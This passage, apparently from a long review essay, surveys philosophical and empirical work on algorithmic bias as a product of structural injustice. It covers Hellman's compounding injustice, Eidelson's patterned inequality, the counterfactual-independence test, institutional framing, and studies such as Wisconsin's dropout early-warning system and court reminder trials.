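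Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, makes a similar complaint about the fairness measures themselves. Most of them concern how to distribute something, such as loans or accurate predictions, and she thinks distributing things differently cannot fix some injustices. In her example, a technology company moves into a growing city and its well-paid staff drive up the price of housing. Mandy, a low-paid single mother, receives an eviction notice and can no longer afford to rent anywhere. Under public pressure, the company offers low-interest loans and allocates them with an algorithm that satisfies a recognized fairness measure. Mandy gets the largest loan available but still cannot afford the rent, and she will probably fall into debt.

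Mandy's case shows that an algorithm can pass a fairness test while doing nothing about the injustice that brought people to it. A defender of fairness measures could fairly object that nobody expected them to repair a housing market. Kasirzadeh worries that companies will still advertise that their algorithms passed.

### How an accurate model repeats a disadvantage

Sandy and Mandy face trouble from many directions at once. The argument about prediction is narrower, and has four steps:

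1. Injustice has left members of some groups with less money, schooling or health, on average, than they would otherwise have had.
2. These differences affect outcomes that institutions care about, such as whether a borrower repays.
3. A model that predicts the outcomes accurately will therefore give members of these groups worse scores on average.
4. Institutions that act on the scores will turn these people down more often, which leaves them with less money, schooling or health again.

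The last step leads back to the first, so the next lender will meet applicants who are even worse off, and this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, accepts that bad data explain a significant part of the gaps between groups, but thinks that accurate data about unequal lives explain another significant part. If a model predicted no worse outcomes for a disadvantaged group than for others, he reasons, then either the model would be distorted or the supposed disadvantage would not really be one.

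Leaving race out of the files does not break the chain at step 3. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, imagines a man named Darnell. Employers interview him less often because his name sounds Black, so he earns less. A lender knows that relying on income excludes many Black applicants, so it uses credit history, health and marital status instead. But low pay may have damaged Darnell's credit, the stress of discrimination may have harmed his health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry. The new variables therefore reflect much of the same discrimination that lowered his income.

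Getting rid of the model would not stop past injustice from affecting decisions either. Sandra Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* traces racial inequality in risk assessment to prediction itself, since every prediction uses the past to guess the future. A loan officer who studies Darnell's file by hand also uses his past to guess whether he will repay.

Eidelson adds that imperfect prediction makes things worse than perfect prediction would, because of the problem Grant calls evidentiary unfairness. In the loan example, a lender who could see the future would make 1,400 loans, 43% of them to group B. A lender using the corrected model makes 1,200 loans, only 33% of them to group B.

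The four steps are causal claims, and someone could accept all of them and still think the lender does nothing wrong. The systemic account also needs a moral premise, and its supporters have offered several.

### Compounding injustice

Hellman's premise concerns what a decision-maker does to the individual affected by the decision. Her main example is Amy, whose partner abused her. Abused women are more likely than others to die in the coming year, so an insurer that sets prices by risk will charge Amy more for life insurance. Although the figures are accurate, Hellman thinks the insurer compounds the injustice Amy suffered, because it uses the abuse as its reason for charging her more and so adds a financial harm to the physical one.

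In Hellman's sense, a person compounds an injustice only if her action makes its effects worse and she acts because of the injustice. Suppose a robbery has left a shopkeeper struggling, and an entrepreneur opens a rival shop down the street. The new shop makes the effects of the robbery worse, but the entrepreneur has not compounded the injustice if she did not choose the time or place because of the robbery.

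Few models contain a variable for having suffered a wrong, so Hellman extends the idea to a wrong's immediate effects. Aliyah lacks skills that employers want because the state unjustly underfunded her school. An employer who rejects her for lacking those skills may know nothing about her school. Hellman thinks the employer still bears some responsibility for deepening the injustice, though less than the state does, because the employer chose which criteria to use and how much weight to give them. The extended idea applies to many more algorithms, but it is unclear which effects count as "immediate", since Darnell's marital status is only an indirect effect of employers ignoring his applications.

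If an act would compound an injustice, the decision-maker has a reason not to do it, but other reasons can outweigh that one. For example, a person may leave an abusive partner even if the partner's behaviour stems from abuse he suffered himself. Hellman thinks the reason is strong enough to decide Amy's case. But a single insurer that ignored abuse would have to raise everyone's prices a little and would lose customers to its rivals, so it may take a law to make all insurers do the same. A 2015 article that she cites counted 42 US states with laws against at least some insurance discrimination of this kind. In hiring and lending, she accepts that the reason may help only applicants who fall just short.

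A lender seldom knows why a particular applicant is poor. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason not to compound an injustice weakens as it becomes less likely that injustice caused the poverty. When accurate data reflect injustice, improving accuracy "will not mitigate this unfairness", according to the abstract of her published article.

### Patterned inequality

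Eidelson doubts that compounding an injustice is a distinct wrong, and thinks other things explain the discomfort about Amy. The insurer is burdening someone who is already badly off through no fault of her own, which would be just as troubling if an illness had raised her risk. The insurer may also seem to accept abuse by treating it as just another factor in pricing.

Eidelson's own objection is to the future effects of patterned inequality, by which he means inequality that follows a socially important trait such as race or sex. He argues that it does damage that the same amount of inequality spread at random would not. When a visible trait correlates with lower skills, employers have reason to use it to judge applicants. People with the trait then have less reason to acquire the skills, which strengthens the correlation. Where groups live apart, losses are concentrated in the same neighbourhoods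 and circles of friends, so one person's failure deprives others of contacts and opportunities. Stigma also makes outsiders slower to help. As an example, he contrasts the American response to crack in Black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

Even perfectly accurate selection of the best-qualified people keeps the pattern going. On this view, the problem with an algorithm's decisions may have little to do with fairness, since every applicant may have been treated fairly. Eidelson says the case for changing the pattern would be equally strong if it had arisen innocently.

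The two views differ on actual cases. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court considered a minimum height for prison guards, which excluded many women. Women's shorter average height is not the result of an injustice, so the rule does not compound one. Eidelson can still object that the rule helps keep women out of a kind of work, but Hellman needs a different objection. If a fraudster empties a man's accounts and leaves him with a poor credit record, a lender that refuses him because of that record compounds an injustice. But the refusal leaves patterned inequality roughly unchanged, because victims of fraud are not a group that society sorts people by. Hellman accepts that patterned inequality does harm but denies that it explains all of the unease about prediction.

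Because Eidelson's complaint depends on consequences, it can also favour the stricter rule. He imagines a bank whose accurate criteria lead to very few mortgages for Black applicants. If the bank relaxed those criteria and many of the new borrowers defaulted and lost their homes, the pattern might get worse, in which case Eidelson would keep the original criteria. Establishing his objection therefore requires evidence about what the extra loans would do, as well as low approval rates.

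Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, give effects a larger role. They draw on theories that understand racism through hierarchy rather than intention, and conclude that using an algorithm is racially discriminatory if it deepens racial stratification, whether or not its error rates are equal. Insurers, for instance, often follow a norm called actuarial fairness, under which each customer's premium should match the expected cost of her claims, whatever the cause of the risk. A woman with a badly paid job and irregular shifts may have to drive through dangerous areas at odd hours, and an insurer that tracks her car and follows this norm will charge her more. Kassam and Marino would ask how such premiums affect the position of Black Americans, who are poorer on average and so more likely to pay them.

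On the systemic account, whether a model is biased depends on how people use it. This seems right, because the same prediction can do good in one place and harm in another. It also makes bias hard to establish. An auditor with the data can calculate error rates in an afternoon, but it may take years to learn how a lender's decisions changed the distribution of wealth.

### Race as a variable

Some researchers hoped to capture discrimination with a single causal question: would this person have received a different score if she had been of another race, with everything else that matters held fixed? Counterfactual fairness, proposed by Matt Kusner and colleagues in 2017, is the best-known version. In 2020 Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann objected that the question treats race or sex as something that can be changed on its own, when each is bound up with the things the researcher wants to hold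 fixed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the objection with a model that predicts who will make a good programmer. The model has no information about sex, but it learns that a mathematics degree is a good sign. On this view, if society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, then being likely to study mathematics is part of being a man, so the model is already using sex when it uses the degree. Imagining a male mathematician as a woman with the same education, to see how the model would score her, therefore gives her only part of a woman's social position.

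Banks can often defend unequal lending decisions by arguing that ethnicity made no difference. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a paper critical of the systemic account, describes a bank whose algorithm refuses members of an ethnic minority more often than other people. The difference in refusal rates disappears after an analyst controls for income, assets, education and credit history. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that the analyst has removed much of what it is to belong to the minority and then compared what remains. The statistical finding is correct, but it does not show that the bank treats the two groups alike.

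The strong form of the objection is that any fairness test that relies on a race label in the data is meaningless for real groups. The weaker form, which is easier to accept, is that researchers must state and defend the idea of race that their test assumes. Naftali Weinberger has replied that a causal test can work if it changes the signals of race instead of race itself. For example, a researcher can send an employer two applications that differ only in the name, one of them Darnell's, and count the replies. This provides good evidence about an employer who reacts to names, but much less about a lender's model that isn't given names and rejects Darnell because of his income.

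Hellman does not need the switch, because she claims that injustice against women causes their lower pay, not that being female causes it.

### Would the evidence survive in a just society?

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) propose a similar test, but they keep race fixed and imagine the injustice gone. They first compare two policing systems. The predictive system uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen and sends extra patrols there. The camera system responds to reports of violent crime by searching nearby footage for suspects and directing officers to the area, using cameras spread evenly over the city. If violent crime is concentrated in minority neighbourhoods, both systems will send more police to them, and innocent residents will face more mistaken stops and uses of force. The predictive system still seems less fair to Loi and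 colleagues, and they expect readers to agree.

Loi and colleagues think the familiar theories cannot explain why. Error rates will differ between groups under both systems. Even if the police demanded stronger evidence before acting on crime records, so that the two systems had equal false positive rates, the unease would remain. They also argue that both systems compound injustice, because injustice explains why the crime is where it is. Hellman might dispute this, because an officer who stops a bystander near a robbery acts on the robbery, and it is not obvious that the robbery is an immediate effect of a wrong done to the bystander.

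The proposed difference lies in the link between the evidence and the outcome. Their test, which they call counterfactual independence, has four steps:

1. Find the mechanism that makes the evidence a sign of the outcome.
2. Decide whether the mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a world much like ours without that injustice, and ask whether the evidence would still be a sign of the outcome.
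4. If it would, the evidence passes. If not, it fails.

For the predictive system, the mechanism starts with redlining, the American practice of denying mortgages to people in Black neighbourhoods, and runs through segregation, lack of investment, poor schools, few jobs and concentrated poverty to more crime. Loi and colleagues argue that without redlining and segregation, crime would be spread more evenly, and a district's past crime would be of little use in predicting its future crime. The crime records therefore fail the test. For the camera system, the mechanism is that a person at the scene reflects light into a lens. Cameras would work equally well in a just society, so the footage passes, even though injustice may be the reason the crime happened on that street.

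Evidence that fails this test can still be used. The failure calls for more caution when the use is punitive, as with extra patrols or detention, and it can strengthen the case for a supportive use. For example, a city could respond to the same crime forecast by improving street lighting and funding local mediation.

The distinction also applies in medicine. Suppose a hospital has too little of a drug and wants to give it to the patients who will benefit most. One patient has diabetes, which makes the drug less effective in her body. Another has no stable housing, so he will struggle to store the drug and keep his appointments. Injustice may have contributed to both problems. But diabetes would reduce the drug's effect in any society, while low income and unstable housing would no longer predict a worse result in a fairer society with equal access to care. Refusing him the drug is therefore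 harder to defend. The hospital could also help him with transport or housing instead, but no such help would make the drug work better for her.

### Where the test is hard to apply

Crime also concentrates in some places for reasons other than injustice. People carry cash, drink and stay out late in entertainment districts, and pickpockets work in busy stations. Loi and colleagues accept that crime records from such places pass the test, as do records of a string of break-ins on one block over a few nights. So a single police database can contain both evidence that passes and evidence that fails, and a model trained on all of it will mix the two. Someone would have to sort the patterns by cause to apply the test.

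Previous convictions are a harder case. They might predict further crime because the same unjust pressures still act on the person, or because police and prosecutors pursue some groups more than others. They might also reflect a trait the person would have in any society. Loi and colleagues suggest that without racial discrimination the correlation between previous convictions and further crime could well disappear. That seems too strong, since some people would presumably offend repeatedly in a just society too.

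This points to a difficulty with the test's wording. Suppose that burglars hit 6% of homes a year in districts with a bad record and 2% elsewhere, and that without segregation the figures would be 3% and 2%. The record would still predict burglary without segregation, though less well, so it seems to pass step 4. But when Loi and colleagues apply the test, they fail crime records because the records' value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies, and this record fails by that standard. One could instead treat the result as a matter of degree and attribute three of the four extra percentage points to segregation, but that would require figures for the just city, which no one has.

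Loi and colleagues admit that nobody knows for certain which relations would hold in a just society. They ask only for reasonable confidence, which is possible in some cases. Eyewitnesses would still see and report suspects in a just society, while lenders could probably learn little about a borrower from a postcode if neither race nor wealth had divided the city into districts. A critic could extend Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection and argue that injustice affects everything, so removing it is no more coherent than switching off race. Loi and colleagues reply that this would rule out judging any causal relation apart from injustice, including the optics of a camera. Their reply works for cameras and drugs, but less well for social patterns like reoffending, which are most of what risk scores use.

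Step 2 raises a different kind of problem because the user must say which mechanisms are unjust, and people who agree about every cause of crime may still disagree about that.

### Whose theory of justice?

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* uses that disagreement to object to the whole systemic account. When regulators, ethics committees or campaigners call an algorithm biased, they are also demanding that somebody fix it, restrict it or compensate people. According to the paper, it is authoritarian to pressure people to meet a moral demand they could reasonably reject. A rejection counts as reasonable only if the disagreement persists between well-motivated people who have equally good evidence and make no mistakes in reasoning. The paper argues that theories of justice are open to this kind of disagreement.

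Egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself. Sufficientarians care about whether everyone has enough, and libertarians about whether people acquired what they have without force or fraud. The paper tests these views on a program that screens for severe diabetic eye disease. Human graders catch 90% of cases. The program catches 97% of cases in an ethnic group M and 100% in everyone else. Both groups do better with the program than with human graders, but it creates a gap between them. Egalitarians have at least one objection to the program, while sufficientarians and libertarians may have none. If the program caught only 89% of cases in group M, it would fall below the existing standard of care, and all three views would give a reason to object. According to the paper, only the program with the 89% rate should be publicly called biased.

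The other half of the objection concerns responsibility. According to the paper, existing accounts of algorithmic bias assume that anyone who adds to a structural injustice acts wrongly. Its counterexample is Taylor Swift, who is white, heterosexual and conventionally good-looking, and who probably owes some of her success to prejudice against people who are not. Each ticket she sells widens an unjust gap. Yet it is hard to believe that she should stop selling tickets, even if the state should tax the proceeds.

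The paper then makes the medical case more realistic. Members of group M miss screening because they have insecure jobs and cannot take time off, so they make up only 7.3% of referrals to specialists although they are at least 20% of diabetics. The program would increase the number of referrals from group M but lower the group's share to 7.1%. For every 1,000 referrals today, 73 come from group M, and with the program there would be 1,109 referrals, about 79 of them from group M. A clinic that used the program would increase an unjust disparity while finding more disease in the group that the disparity harms. The paper questions whether a clinic has to solve job insecurity with a diagnostic tool, and suggests that reasonable people could deny that using the program is wrong in any respect.

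### A reply

The point about contributions does not apply to most of the accounts it is aimed at. Young thought that people acting permissibly can produce structural injustice, as in Sandy's case, and Lin and Chen repeat this when they define AI bias. Young also held that such people share some responsibility for reform, which is different from accusing them of wrongdoing. Hellman's condition about reasons excludes Swift's case, because Swift does not sell tickets to anyone on account of another singer's mistreatment. Eidelson does not need to say that the lender wrongs anybody. The point applies more to Kassam and Marino, who judge an act by what it contributes to racial hierarchy and would need some way to exclude contributions as remote as the sale of a concert ticket.

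The charge of egalitarianism also applies less widely than it first appears. Amy's partner assaulted her, which is an injustice on any theory, and Hellman asks only whether an insurer should add to the damage. Eidelson argues that patterned inequality makes people miserable, which a utilitarian can care about without valuing equality for its own sake. The paper itself concedes that some American fortunes go back to slavery, white supremacist violence and laws that kept Black people out of markets. Libertarians count all of these as illicit force, so they may have to call some of the resulting inequality unjust as well. This reasoning would not apply to a group that had fallen behind without force or fraud.

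The paper's proposed definition has a further problem. An algorithm is biased against a group only if it is less accurate for that group, using it violates even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice, and its users are shirking a responsibility. The first condition assumes the statistical account's conclusion. If the bank's algorithm is equally accurate for the minority and for everyone else, it cannot be biased under this definition, however the minority came to be poor, and no theory of justice is needed to reach that conclusion. A supporter of the systemic account could stop calling the algorithm biased and still ask whether the bank should lend.

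The objection has real force in the case of the eye-disease program. If "biased" means "widens an existing gap", the program is biased, but it would be perverse to withdraw it and leave more people in group M to go blind. Eidelson's bank example shows the same for lending. A gap is a reason to look at what happens to the people affected, but it doesn't settle whether the policy is wrong.

The paper's argument from reasonable disagreement exempts ordinary moral argument and a chief executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to use. It seems to exempt Hellman's advice to lenders about what to weigh as well. It would not exempt a law forbidding lenders to act on certain accurate predictions, and in that case the paper defaults to the least demanding reasonable theory. That default disadvantages Darnell. The bank has power over him too, and people can reasonably dispute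 its assumption that only the likelihood of repayment matters. A defender of the paper could answer that a bank makes no moral demand on anyone when it declines to lend.

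## The systemic account: the institutions that use the model

A bank also decides what a low score leads to. It can refuse the applicant, offer her a smaller loan, ask for more documents or send the file to a loan officer, and it can choose whether to let her appeal. A researcher who tests only the model learns nothing about these choices. Some supporters of the systemic account therefore look for bias in the whole process by which an institution reaches a decision and acts on it. They mostly accept the argument about accurate data from an unjust society, but they think institutions add wrongs of their own, some of which would remain even if every applicant had started with the same advantages.

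### The framing error

Computer scientists learn early to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs, and to ignore whatever surrounds it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this habit misleads people who want fair results. They call the mistake the framing trap, the failure to model the entire system in which fairness is supposed to hold. The narrowest frame covers only how well a model's scores match the labels. Most fairness research uses a wider frame that also covers the data and the differences between groups. Selbst and colleagues want a frame that includes the people and institutions acting on the scores.

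Their main case is a court that uses risk scores to decide whom to release before trial. The seller of such a tool might guarantee that, at certain thresholds, treatment will differ between racial groups by no more than a few percent. But the guarantee covers only the tool's recommendations, and a judge decides who goes to jail. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool recommends release for 60% of both white and Black defendants. The judge follows every recommendation except one in four of the release recommendations for Black defendants. She therefore releases 60% of white defendants and 45% of Black defendants, but an audit of the tool would show no gap.

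A gap between groups can also appear when no judge treats them differently. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites research by Megan Stevenson on Kentucky, where introducing risk assessment benefited white defendants more than Black ones. Within any one county, the two groups saw similar increases in release. But judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas.

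In a hypothetical example, judges in a rural county and a city start using the same tool. The county has 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and its judges raise the release rate by 20 percentage points for both groups. The city has 50 of each, and its judges raise the rate by 5 points for both groups. Across both places, the release rate rises by 14.6 points for white defendants and 7.5 points for Black defendants, and inspecting the tool would not reveal why.

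A score can also change what an institution tries to do. Judges sentence people for several reasons, including deterrence, rehabilitation and confining dangerous people. A risk score addresses only the last, and Selbst and colleagues worry that judges will come to give that reason more weight because it has a number attached. They recommend that designers model at least one human or institutional element together with the software, and say openly which parts of the process a fairness guarantee covers.

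### Reform before and after the decision

Green (2022) would find this analysis too narrow even if judges followed every score. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, he imagines a risk tool that never makes a mistake. It satisfies both calibration and error-rate parity, since perfect prediction is one of the exceptions to the theorem. But past and present discrimination has created conditions that put Black Americans at higher risk of committing crimes, so the court would still jail a larger share of Black defendants. Green calls the usual approach "formal" algorithmic fairness because it examines a single decision in isolation. He proposes a "substantive" version that also examines what produced the gap between groups and what happens to people who receive a bad score.

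A reformer using Green's method first asks whether the gap reflects a social hierarchy, such as a racial one, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the ordinary fairness measures are good enough. Otherwise she looks for ways to shrink the gap before the decision is made, which Green calls the relational response, and ways to make less depend on the outcome, which he calls the structural response. She asks whether an algorithm would help only after looking for these reforms.

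For pretrial detention, the relational response includes wider access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which Green says reduce crime. The structural response includes jailing fewer people before trial and supporting those at high risk. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. This is weaker evidence than a controlled trial would give, because crime may have been falling there for other reasons. Algorithms can have a supporting role, and several states already use them to clear old criminal records.

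Green says that such reforms escape the impossibility theorem. This could be literally true of the relational response, because the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved would disappear if base rates became equal. The structural response does not change the mathematics. If a high score brought a defendant a bus pass and a caseworker instead of detention, false positive rates would still differ between groups, but a false positive would do much less harm. Green's wording allows for this, saying that the problem would either not arise or not be so concerning.

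### What a loan officer should ask

Other philosophers keep the focus on the single decision but want a person to think it through. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) start from an old principle of fair procedure, that like cases should be treated alike. In their example, a mortgage lender has a highly accurate model and gives the same answer to everyone with the same credit risk. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. A couple live in a formerly redlined district with underfunded schools, beside a polluting highway. Another applicant presents the same risk but has faced no comparable disadvantage. The lender treats them all alike, but Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that their cases differ, because injustice explains some of the scores and not others. They conclude that the procedure is unjust,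 as well as its results.

In their view, removing race from the files does not help, because it stops the lender from seeing how much injustice has shaped the scores. Injustice also affects data that seem unrelated to race. Formerly redlined neighbourhoods, for example, have more pavement and fewer trees, so they are hotter, and a model might use average temperature to predict credit risk.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach say that a loan officer commits "doxastic negligence" if she decides how to treat an applicant purely because of the model's output, without asking whether that output should settle the matter. She is at fault even if her decision happens to be right. In their view, she should consider options besides approval and refusal, such as a different interest rate, and ask how a refusal would affect the applicant and whether she is biased herself. If she is reasonably certain that injustice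 has put the applicant in a worse position than someone with the same score, she should offer more lenient terms. If she is unsure, she should give the applicant the benefit of the doubt while she finds out more.

One worry is that a lender working this way would decide very little. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that speed is worth little if it spreads injustice on a large scale, and that officers can approve loans provisionally while they keep looking. They also argue that hasty judgments are dangerous because people's biases are more likely to match the existing injustice than to oppose it.

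That last argument also counts against their remedy. If loan officers tend to share the prevailing prejudices, giving them more discretion could reproduce the invented court's gap between 60% and 45%. Green reports that judges have responded to risk scores in punitive and racially biased ways. In one study that Narayanan cites, only 10% of judges did better than the algorithm's predictions when they overruled it. Human deliberation may still be worth having, but a lender would need to record when its officers depart from the score and check how those loans turn out. Leniency can also hurt a borrower who defaults and loses her home, as in Eidelson's bank example.

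### Narayanan's category error

Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks that asking whether an algorithm is fair is usually a category error. It attributes to one component a property that only the whole decision-making system can have. (Selbst and colleagues had used the same phrase in 2019.)

He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in the COMPAS scores. One could still object to jailing people for crimes they have not yet committed, or to scores that defendants can hardly understand or challenge. Most statistical fairness measures compare groups, so they cannot detect a wrong that an institution does to everyone.

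Narayanan's main example is hiring software. Companies that sell it advertise that it has passed bias audits, which reassures customers. But as far as he knows, no vendor has let independent researchers test whether its product predicts how well people do their jobs. Some products score applicants on a recorded video, and others on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. When journalists tested a video tool called Retorio, the same video received much higher scores after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses.

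A program that scored job applicants at random would do well in many bias audits, because on average every group would get the same scores and the same error rates. Narayanan thinks it would still harm people by making them perform for a machine to get a job. Employers use such programs mostly to fill jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. The burden therefore falls on people with lower incomes, which an audit of one employer's software will not show.

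Narayanan suspects that employers tolerate such tools because ordinary interviews don't pick workers well either, and software is cheaper. He calls the audit "a bandage for a bandage" because the software hides a broken hiring process and the audit helps the software hide it.

He accepts that complaints about discrimination have sometimes worked. Amazon scrapped a CV screener that was biased against women, a British police force changed a tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods, and Meta altered its advertising system. But he finds few such cases, and he traces the failure of other complaints to three root causes.

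Sometimes the gap results from an institution that works badly, as in hiring. Reformers then have to change that institution, and a general campaign for fair algorithms is a poor way to do it.

In other cases, people lack procedural protections such as an explanation or an appeal. Governments have often used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud based on flawed data, without letting them appeal. A scandal over one such system led the Dutch cabinet to resign in 2021. Providing these protections requires staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive.

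The remaining cause is political disagreement. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it chose the areas for efficiency and cost. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but he doubts scholars can establish how much of a country's history a retailer should have to correct. He would leave that question to democratic politics. He also criticizes fairness researchers for doing little to change public opinion.

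The three causes fit his examples well. But he chose the examples himself, so they cannot show how often each cause occurs or how many discriminatory algorithms companies fixed before anyone wrote about them.

### Algorithmic bureaucracies

Narayanan wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies" instead of fair algorithms. These are organizations in which officials and software together set policies and apply them to individual cases. He uses "bureaucracy" as a neutral term that covers private companies too.

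Traditional bureaucracies rarely set out their goals in advance. The political scientist Charles Lindblom observed in 1959 that officials compare a few concrete policies and discover their priorities by choosing among them. A model needs a stated target before anyone can train it, so somebody has to pick one, possibly an engineer who picks whatever is easiest to measure. Narayanan says the move to algorithms in organ transplants has, with little public debate, favoured getting the most benefit from each organ over other values, such as what particular patients deserve.

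Someone must also choose the risk threshold for detention. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, so it would be justified only if a defendant were extremely dangerous. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify such defendants. People's answers to hypothetical questions about jail may be unreliable, but if the finding is roughly right, it counts against detention based on these tools, whatever their error rates.

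Finally, staff handle cases that the policy did not foresee. Judges who overrule a risk score often do so for moral reasons that the designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. Some of these decisions would count as mistakes in a comparison of the judges' predictions with the algorithm's.

### When many employers use one model

The framing error can also occur across institutions, where no single one can see it. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral concern, since an applicant rejected by one employer for having a long surname can apply elsewhere. It becomes a concern when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the same people may then be rejected everywhere for no good reason. By 2021, more than a third of Fortune 100 companies used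 the same screening product, HireVue.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and every employer rejects half of them for some arbitrary reason. If the five reasons are unrelated, about 31 people will be rejected by all five. If the employers share a model, all five will reject the same 500 people. Each employer rejects half its applicants in both cases, and the rejected people may be spread evenly across races and sexes, so an auditor who visits only one employer will see no difference between the two cases.

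In *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern in commercial programs that classify text, images and speech, using 11 datasets. They found cases in each field that every program got wrong. When a program improved, it mostly improved on cases that at least one rival already got right, so the people whom every program failed gained little.

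Buying models from different companies may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues tested more than 350 language models, partly on screening CVs. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. These are tests of models, and nobody has yet counted how many actual jobseekers are shut out by such shared errors.

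### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

If bias lies in the whole decision process, changing something other than the model should sometimes do as much good as improving it. One of the more detailed studies of this comes from Wisconsin, where about 90% of high-school pupils graduate on time. In 2019–20 the rate was over 94% for white pupils and 75% for Black pupils. From 2012 to 2023 the state ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil to predict whether they would graduate on time. It sorted pupils into low, moderate and high risk, and recommended that schools attend to the high-risk group first.

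*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the risk scores of about 215,000 pupils. The predictions were informative, since nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

The state assigned the labels by a cut-off, which makes it possible to test whether they helped anyone. Pupils just on either side of the cut-off are almost identical, but only those on one side are labelled high risk, so a jump in graduation at that point would suggest that the label had brought them help. Being labelled high rather than moderate risk was associated with a 4.8-point increase in graduation. The estimate is based on 1,888 pupils, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6 points, so the true effect could be zero. It also applies only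 to pupils near the cut-off, and the effect on others may be larger or smaller.

Earlier trials of similar systems were not encouraging either. One randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to adopt an early warning system. After a year, the assigned schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others but did no better on suspensions or low grades.

Wisconsin's scores also had a statistical fault: they underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for white pupils. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, white pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-white pupils around 0.6. Since schools were supposed to help those with the lowest scores first, white pupils would come before non-white pupils at the same actual risk. A supporter of the statistical account could reasonably say that the state should have corrected this, and Perdomo and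 colleagues agree.

But they doubt that schools needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on everything in the files and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size, spending and local income. They then compared the 11% of pupils whom each model rated most at risk, the same share that the state labelled high risk:

| | All facts | School and district facts only |
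|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Boys | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below average | 1.1 | 0.7 |

If extra help raises every such pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, both lists lead to the same number of extra graduates. The school-based list is also cheaper to make, and it allows help that schools cannot give to one pupil at a time, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and over 90% of their pupils qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), an American news outlet, that targeting whole schools is a much more actionable way to improve graduation.

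The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that help raises the graduation rate by five points on either list. The test data covered about 40,000 pupils, so each list has about 4,400 names, and five points means 220 extra graduates from either. If help instead works for one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate on time, the lists give different results. The individual list contains about 1,716 such pupils and the school list about 1,408, so the individual list gives about 215 extra graduates and the school list 176. Perdomo and colleagues plausibly propose, but did not test, that pupils on the school list may respond better to help because their higher attendance and test scores suggest they are closer to graduating.

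Targeting by school also misses struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the pupils in the test data were left off the school list even though the fuller model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. And the approach works only because Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to a place like New York City without further study.

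They conclude that the state lacks help that reliably works, and that finding the pupils who need it is not the hard part. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about courses of study with strict prerequisites. It estimates that students' early academic progress has an effect of about 25 percentage points on dropout. In its sample, the curriculum's pace did not suit the preparation of 66% of entering students, and it recommends changing the order and pace of courses as well as supporting individuals.

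### Reminders and extra places

Pretrial risk tools often predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing, and Selbst and colleagues ask whether missing one is in practice a proxy for being poor. A defendant may have forgotten the date or been unable to leave work. The court can respond to the predicted risk by detaining her or by texting her a reminder.

Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court*, studied people summoned to court in New York City for low-level offences. In a randomized trial, text reminders reduced missed appearances by 21%. A redesigned summons form, with the date and place more prominent, reduced them by 13%.

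Chohlas-Wood and colleagues later ran a randomized trial of automated court reminders with clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. Judges issued warrants for missed court dates against 12.1% of clients who received no reminders and 9.7% of those who did. The reminders also reduced the share jailed for missing court from 6.6% to 5.2%. These are good results for a cheap intervention that requires no prediction about anyone. But most of the people who would have missed court still missed it, and a lower overall rate does not necessarily mean a smaller gap between racial groups.

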